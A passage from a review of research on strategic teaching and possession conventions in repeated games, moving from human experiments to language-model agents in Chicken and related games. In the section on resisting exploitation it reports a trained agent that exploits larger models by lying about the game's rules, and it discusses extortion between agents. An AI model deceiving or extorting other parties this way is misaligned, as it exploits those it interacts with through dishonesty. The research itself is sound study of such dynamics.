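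In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against learning algorithms that either mimicked people or maximised profit. How much people cooperated depended on which type they faced and how it played. The experiment doesn't show whether people would fight a learning program until it gave way.

### People teaching other people

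When both players are human, the experimenter doesn't know either one's learning rule and has to infer foresight from their behaviour. One way to do this is to test whether a model that includes forward-looking players fits the data better than one without them. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, assumed a mixture of myopic learners and sophisticated players who forecast what everyone else will do. Some of the sophisticated players plan several rounds ahead and choose the actions with the highest discounted value, taking into account how those actions affect the learners.

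Camerer and colleagues estimated the model on two kinds of games. In a p-beauty contest, each player names a number, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average. In a repeated trust game, a player can honour or abuse the trust of others who are unsure what type of player they face. The model with sophisticated players described and predicted behaviour better than the model with myopic learners alone. As an account of reputation, it also predicted better than an extension of the standard approach, in which people reason about the player's possible types. This suggests that an intruder could build a reputation even with owners who only learn from experience. But the better fit is indirect evidence, since nobody observed what the players were trying to do.

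Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence*, came closer to observing teaching. In every round, players chose an action and stated how likely each of their opponent's actions was, and they were paid for accurate forecasts. A player who keeps choosing a poor reply to their own forecast may be teaching. In the main experiment, 64 students at New York University played two games, each for 20 rounds with a fixed partner. Each game had three actions per player and a single equilibrium in pure strategies, and no other outcome was better for both players.

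Pairs settled on the equilibrium in 17 of 32 cases in one game and 16 of 32 in the other. On average, the first player to switch to the equilibrium action did so three to four rounds before their own forecasts justified it. The partner's actions changed at almost the same time as the partner's forecasts. Hyndman and colleagues acknowledge that part of this difference may come from how they classified the players, because whoever switches first is more likely to switch ahead of their own forecasts.

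Some attempts to teach also failed. In pairs that never settled on an equilibrium, Hyndman and colleagues counted 22 cases where a player chose the equilibrium action for at least three rounds in a row and then usually gave up. These attempts lasted 5.6 rounds on average, although most lasted only three or four and one lasted all 20. One player kept playing the equilibrium action for ten rounds while their partner's forecasts barely changed. The partner would have earned 37% more by settling on the equilibrium in the fourth round.

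Teaching seems to have worked better when the partner gave less weight to earlier rounds. Hyndman and colleagues estimated this weight, γ, for each player, where γ = 0 means that only the last round counts and γ = 1 means that all rounds count equally, as in fictitious play. Players who followed a teacher had an average γ of 0.56 in one game and 0.62 in the other, while players in pairs that never settled averaged 0.85 in both.

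These estimates can be applied roughly to possession. In the standard game, an owner with a long peaceful history yields after n fights in a row if γⁿ is below 1/2. This takes two fights if γ is 0.56 or 0.62, and five if it is 0.85. A long peace would give most such owners little protection, although some players had a γ of 1 and would remember all of it. The intruder's impatience might protect owners better, since many failed teachers gave up after three or four rounds.

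The large-population theory predicts less teaching when players change partners every round. In Hyndman and colleagues' experiment, random matching reduced equilibrium play in the first ten rounds from 57% to 29% in one game and from 46% to 15% in the other. Equilibrium play under random matching eventually reached 93% in the first game, probably because players learned to discard bad options, which doesn't require a teacher. These results fit the prediction, although each random-matching session had only 20 subjects.

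People also appear to respond to costs and benefits when deciding whether to teach. *Learning and Sophistication* (Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann, 2009) used four games with one good and one bad equilibrium, varying how much one player could gain from teaching and how much it cost. The last column below comes from the 2012 reanalysis by Hyndman and colleagues, whose percentages imply 15 to 19 pairs per game. The third column follows from the payoffs, assuming the pair would otherwise stay at the bad equilibrium for all 20 rounds.

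| Gain per round after success | Cost per round of teaching | Longest worthwhile campaign | Pairs that settled on the good equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 4 | 17 rounds | 53% |
| 28 | 12 | 13 rounds | 38% |
| 8 | 4 | 13 rounds | 42% |
| 8 | 12 | 7 rounds | 27% |

Pairs reached the good equilibrium most often where a player could run the longest campaign and still come out ahead, and least often where only a short one was worthwhile, but there were so few pairs that these differences are uncertain. Asking players for forecasts may encourage strategic thinking. In one of the two main games of the 2012 experiment, 25% of pairs settled when players weren't asked for forecasts and 50% when they were, although this difference could be due to chance.

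### When each player wants to lead

Both players prefer the good equilibrium in those four games, so the teacher does the learner a favour. An intruder who teaches an owner to yield does so at the owner's expense. The game in Terracol and Vaksmann (2009), in *Dumbing down rational players*, is much closer to this situation. Two of its three actions form a game of Chicken with unequal payoffs. Here they are named "fight" and "yield", and each cell gives the payoff of the type 1 player first:

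| | Type 2 fights | Type 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Type 1 fights** | 10, 20 | 44, 46 |
| **Type 1 yields** | 30, 60 | 40, 52 |

The third action is a mild form of resistance. A player who chooses it earns as much as by yielding, unless the opponent fights, which lowers the player's earnings by 6 or 8 points. But it makes fighting worse for the opponent than yielding. If both players choose it, they reach a compromise equilibrium in which they earn 40 and 52 points.

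Terracol and Vaksmann had 20 fixed pairs play this game for 30 rounds and had another 36 people play it with changing partners. They dropped three of the fixed pairs because some players stated inconsistent forecasts or never varied their forecasts or actions. This may have removed a few of the most stubborn players, who would be especially interesting here.

The reanalysis by Hyndman and colleagues found that three of the other 17 pairs had settled on an equilibrium by round 20 and nine by round 30. The type 1 player led in five of the nine and the type 2 player in four. None settled on the compromise. Terracol and Vaksmann found that players chose actions with a poor immediate payoff when doing so was likely to change the opponent's behaviour to their advantage, and that the more tenacious teachers could reach their favourite outcome at the opponent's expense. In the eight pairs that never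 settled, the players may have been waiting for each other to give up, or may have learned slowly.

These players could have used their types as a cue, because each player's type was fixed throughout. The even split isn't evidence that they did, but nine pairs are too few to rule it out. Each pair learned separately, so a convention couldn't spread from one pair to the next. The payoffs gave type 1 players slightly more reason to persist. For them, a campaign of up to 12 rounds was better than yielding for 30 rounds to an opponent who always fights, while the limit for type 2 players was 10 rounds. The stakes were small, since leading in every round instead of following was worth only €3.36.

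None of these experiments tested an attempt to overturn a possession cue, and they were short for that purpose. In the standard game without discounting, an intruder can profitably fight up to 13 times to make an owner yield if the two meet 20 times, 19 times if they meet 30 times, and 26 times if they meet 40 times. A fictitious-play owner that has already had 20 peaceful contests would take 21 fights to yield, so fighting would be worthwhile only in the 40-round design.

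Dürsch and colleagues' method would suit such a test. People could play Hawk-Dove as intruders against computer-controlled owners that had already learned to fight, and the experimenter could vary how many fights it took for each owner to yield. If people were planning ahead, they would keep fighting the owners that would yield before the break-even point and avoid fighting the others.

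## Experiments with language-model agents

The computer opponents in Dürsch and colleagues' experiment followed rules that a programmer had chosen. A language model can play the same kind of game from a written description, and it can learn about its opponent in two ways. Training changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text, and those changes last. The model can also adapt during a conversation, because the conversation so far (its context) affects what it writes next. That adaptation is lost when the conversation ends, unless the text is saved. An intruder could try to teach an owner through either kind of learning, and researchers have studied both, though in games without owners or intruders.

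### Steering another model's training

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (October 2025, published at ICLR 2026), Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi adapted M-FOS and SHAPER to language models and called the result ShapeLLM. Two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from 2024, played Chicken in episodes of 20 rounds. In each round, both copies read the payoffs and answered S to swerve or G to go straight. If both swerved, each got 2. If only one went straight, it got 3 and the other got 1. If both went straight, they crashed and each got −5. Subtracting 1 from every payoff gives Hawk-Dove with V = 2 and C = 14.

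One copy, the naive learner, received only both players' moves from the previous round as input and updated its weights after every episode. The other copy, the shaper, updated its weights only after each trial of five episodes and was trained to maximize its total reward over the trial. Its input also included a running count of how often each combination of moves had occurred since the trial began, so it could detect changes in the naive learner's behavior.

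Over a 100-round trial, the shaper can gain by crashing at first if this makes its opponent swerve later. Compared with swerving while the opponent goes straight, each crash loses the shaper 6 points and each later win gains it 2, so it could crash up to 24 times and still come out ahead. But the naive learner's weights change only every 20 rounds. If the learner went straight every time until an update changed its behavior, the shaper would come out ahead if that took one update, but not if it took two.

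The table gives average payoffs per round after training, from ten runs in the first row and five in each of the others.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Naive, with running counts | Naive | 2.60 | 1.38 |
| Naive, with running counts | Naive, answering N or M | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Shaper | Naive | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Shaper | Naive, answering N or M | 2.99 | 1.01 |

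In every run, two naive learners settled on an outcome where one went straight and the other swerved. Their averages were equal, so each player must have won about half of the runs. The shaper won nearly every round, and crashes had almost disappeared by the end of training, as expected when a forward-looking player exploits a myopic one.

The second and third rows come from a check on whether the extra information alone gave the shaper its advantage. A naive learner with running counts for the current episode at first seemed to benefit from them, but it had also started out more aggressive than its opponent. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the letters for the opponent's moves from S and G to N and M, the opponent started out more aggressive and won every run. The shaper beat this opponent too. Between naive learners, then, a small initial imbalance decided who yielded, as in the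 simpler models of myopic learning.

This check doesn't rule out that the shaper's result in Chicken came from slower learning rather than planning. The shaper's learning rate was a tenth of the naive learner's, and it waited longer between updates. With these payoffs, swerving is the better reply to anyone who goes straight more than a seventh of the time, so a player that changes slowly might win just because its faster opponent gives way first. The control runs used the same learning rate for both players, so they can't separate this effect from planning.

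Garcia Segura and colleagues also varied the naive learner's starting habits. The most aggressive version most resembled an owner used to winning. Assuming the paper lists a player's own move first, this version began training with a 98% chance of going straight after a round it had won and an 89% chance after a crash. The shaper still averaged 2.95 against it. This is better evidence about firm habits than Lu and colleagues' random starting policies, but the naive learner's habit came from the model's response to particular letters rather than from experience defending anything.

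The shaper had more trouble when it initially chose the same move almost every time. When the prompt listed the moves in reverse order, both models swerved about 99% of the time at first. Garcia Segura and colleagues had to add a temporary reward for trying both moves, and even then one of the five runs stayed at mutual swerving. M-FOS has the same difficulty finding a campaign when its search starts from the convention.

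Gemma-2-2b-it has about two billion parameters, and it chose its moves here without written reasoning. The experiment shows that one language model can steer another's training through play alone, but not whether a much larger current model would be steered by the same tactic, recognise it, or use it more effectively. It also doesn't show how two shapers would affect each other, since the shaper faced only naive learners. The result applies most directly to models that keep training on their own interactions. An owner with fixed weights can't be taught this way, although it may still adapt within a conversation.

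### Adapting within a conversation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied this faster kind of learning in small recurrent networks rather than language models. Their only game was a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Players scored 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1.

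Weis and colleagues had their agents play half of their training games against one another and half against simple players with randomly chosen responses to the previous round. Each agent had to work out which kind of opponent it faced from the opponent's moves. Agents trained this way came to cooperate with each other, but they ended up defecting if the researchers identified the opponent at the start or removed the random players.

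To find out why, they separated the process into three steps:

1. An agent trained only against the random players learned to recognise its opponent's strategy within a game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, using the first agent's readiness to adapt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. They then trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and the weight updates reinforced the change.

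The last step was less reliable with advantage actor-critic, a standard training method. Pairs trained that way moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection. Pairs trained with Weis and colleagues' new method, which plans by simulating the next 15 rounds, did not return to defection.

The first two steps should carry over to Hawk-Dove. An owner that adapts within a conversation will yield to an intruder that keeps fighting. Suppose, for example, that an owner's training opponents each fought with a fixed probability, and these probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. After h fights and d peaceful contests, the owner should expect its current opponent to fight next with probability (h + 1)/(h + d + 2). In the standard game, it should yield once this probability exceeds one half, which happens when fights outnumber peaceful contests.

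This is almost the same as fictitious play, except that the tally restarts with each conversation, so a single fight would be enough in a new conversation. A long peace therefore protects this kind of owner only if its context includes a record of that peace, or if training has made fighting for its property a habit.

The third step is much less likely to carry over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two extortioners can both give in and each do better than if they kept defecting. In Hawk-Dove, where extortion can mean fighting every time, two extortioners who both give in share the prize, but each can then gain by fighting again. Retaliation might keep them sharing, as tit-for-tat can, or one might give in first and keep losing. Because both face the same pressure, it doesn't determine which of them should yield, but a possession cue could if the agents had learned to use it.

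### Resisting exploitation

Agents could also learn to punish anyone who tries to exploit them. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct using Advantage Alignment. They also designed a game called Trust-and-Split, which has something like a possession cue.

Two players divide ten coins in each round. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players send one message each, then simultaneously state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their requests. Both hands and requests become public before the next round.

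The players earn the most if the one with the losing hand lets the other take everything. Each then averages 50 per round, because each gets the winning hand about equally often. If both always ask for all ten coins, they average 27.5. The efficient rule resembles a possession convention in which players swap roles, but the winning hand also makes the coins more valuable, whereas the cue in the basic model is arbitrary.

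Unlike the possession convention, the rule is not self-enforcing. Asking for all the coins is the best choice in any single round, whatever the other player does, so only the prospect of retaliation can make a player ask for less. As expected, ordinary reinforcement learning produced greedy agents in every family of models that Piche and colleagues tried. In Trust-and-Split, these agents reported their hands honestly but then asked for all the coins.

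Agents trained with Advantage Alignment did better, averaging 41.6 with one another. Against greedy agents they earned 26.2 and their opponents 30.0, whereas unconditional cooperators earned 17.5 and their greedy opponents 50.6. In one example, an agent answered a greedy request with one of its own, then went back to cooperating once its opponent did. But two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts to apply the method to another model, Olmo3 7B, failed during training.

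Piche and colleagues then froze one agent's weights and trained a new agent to earn as much as it could against the frozen one. The new agent learned to cooperate with a frozen agent that had been trained with Advantage Alignment. But it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, after about 50 training steps. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result.

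These experiments weaken the objection to M-FOS that a forward-looking intruder can't practise on the owner it will meet. If the owner is a widely available language model, the intruder may be able to practise on an exact copy.

The newcomer sometimes won by lying about the rules. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. An intruder that can talk might likewise persuade an owner that the intruder was there first. Honest uncertainty about roles tends to cause fights, but a successful lie makes the true owner yield, so the convention appears to work even though the wrong player gets the prize.

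The success of Advantage Alignment against greedy opponents may not extend to Hawk-Dove. In Trust-and-Split, the best reply to a greedy request is another greedy request, so a player loses nothing by retaliating. In the standard Hawk-Dove game, an owner who fights back against a determined intruder loses 1 each time. The owner would have to accept those losses to resist exploitation, and Trust-and-Split doesn't test whether a player is willing to do that.

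### Small groups that overturn a convention

In a large population, an intruder may need other intruders to be aggressive too before owners yield. In theory, myopic owners yield once the share of aggressive intruders reaches V/C. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, measured a comparable threshold among language models, although in a game where all players have the same interests.

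The agents met in random pairs, and each named a letter. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent usually remembered its last five meetings. Populations of 24 agents settled on a shared letter with all four models tested. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within about 15 rounds per agent, while Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

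Ashery and colleagues then started populations from an established convention and added agents that always named a different letter. If agents chose the best reply to the whole population, the newcomers would need to make up more than half of it to overturn the convention. The measured thresholds ranged from 2% for Llama 3, or about one agent in a population of 48, to 67% for Llama 2.

Much of this variation came from differences between the letters. Even when agents were equally likely to choose either of two letters at first, their responses to early successes and failures tended to favour one of them. A convention based on the favoured letter was harder to overturn. With Llama 3.1, populations abandoned the less favoured letter even without committed agents. Language models might also favour either a possession convention or its reverse, even though both have the same payoffs in the standard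 game, but only an experiment could show which one a given model favours.

Short memories probably helped the committed agents. A Llama 3.1 agent that matched its first partner but not its second switched to the second partner's letter 84% or 94% of the time, depending on which letter it had been using. These agents were at the start of the game and remembered only two meetings, so they may have reacted more strongly than agents with a full memory would. But the result resembles the theoretical case where players respond only to their last contest and a single aggressor can destroy a convention.

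The thresholds also depend on how long the experiment runs. For most models, Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned only if the population switched within 30 rounds, and a smaller group might have succeeded later. The prompt also described a 100-round game with one partner, although partners kept changing. An agent that looked ahead would have expected to meet its partner again, which would have given it a mistaken reason to teach that partner.

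The naming game has no winner or loser. After the population switches letters, the committed agents earn no more than anyone else. The game is therefore most like a possession game where everybody is owner and intruder equally often. The experiment shows that a few committed language-model agents can sometimes replace a convention, but not whether they could do so against agents who would lose from the change.

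### Newer models in Chicken

More recent models played Chicken in *GT-HarmBench* (February 2026), a set of safety tests based on game theory. Both agents cooperated in 77% of Chicken cases. Models that defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma also had some tendency to defect in Chicken.

Cooperation in Chicken means swerving, so these agents mostly avoided a crash because both swerved, apparently without any rule about who should give way. An opponent that notices they usually swerve can exploit them by going straight.

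Other benchmarks reveal less about who yields. *M3-BENCH* (January 2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scores between 79 and 91 out of 100 on its three measures in Chicken. The scores grade how the models behaved, so they can't be converted into a rate of fighting. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026) pairs Chicken with a version in which the penalty for crashing is larger, a useful test of whether models yield more readily when fights are more dangerous.

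*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (May 2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini play a related game of up to ten periods. In each period, each side either attacks or does nothing. The first attack ends the game, so neither side can teach the other by fighting repeatedly, which is the behaviour that matters most for a possession convention.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older experiment in which GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option in a repeated game where the two players prefer different equilibria. People typically learn to take turns in this game. GPT-4 could predict its partner's alternating pattern when asked, but it didn't use the prediction in its own play. Newer models may behave differently, but a test of foresight in language models would still have to examine their moves as well as their forecasts.
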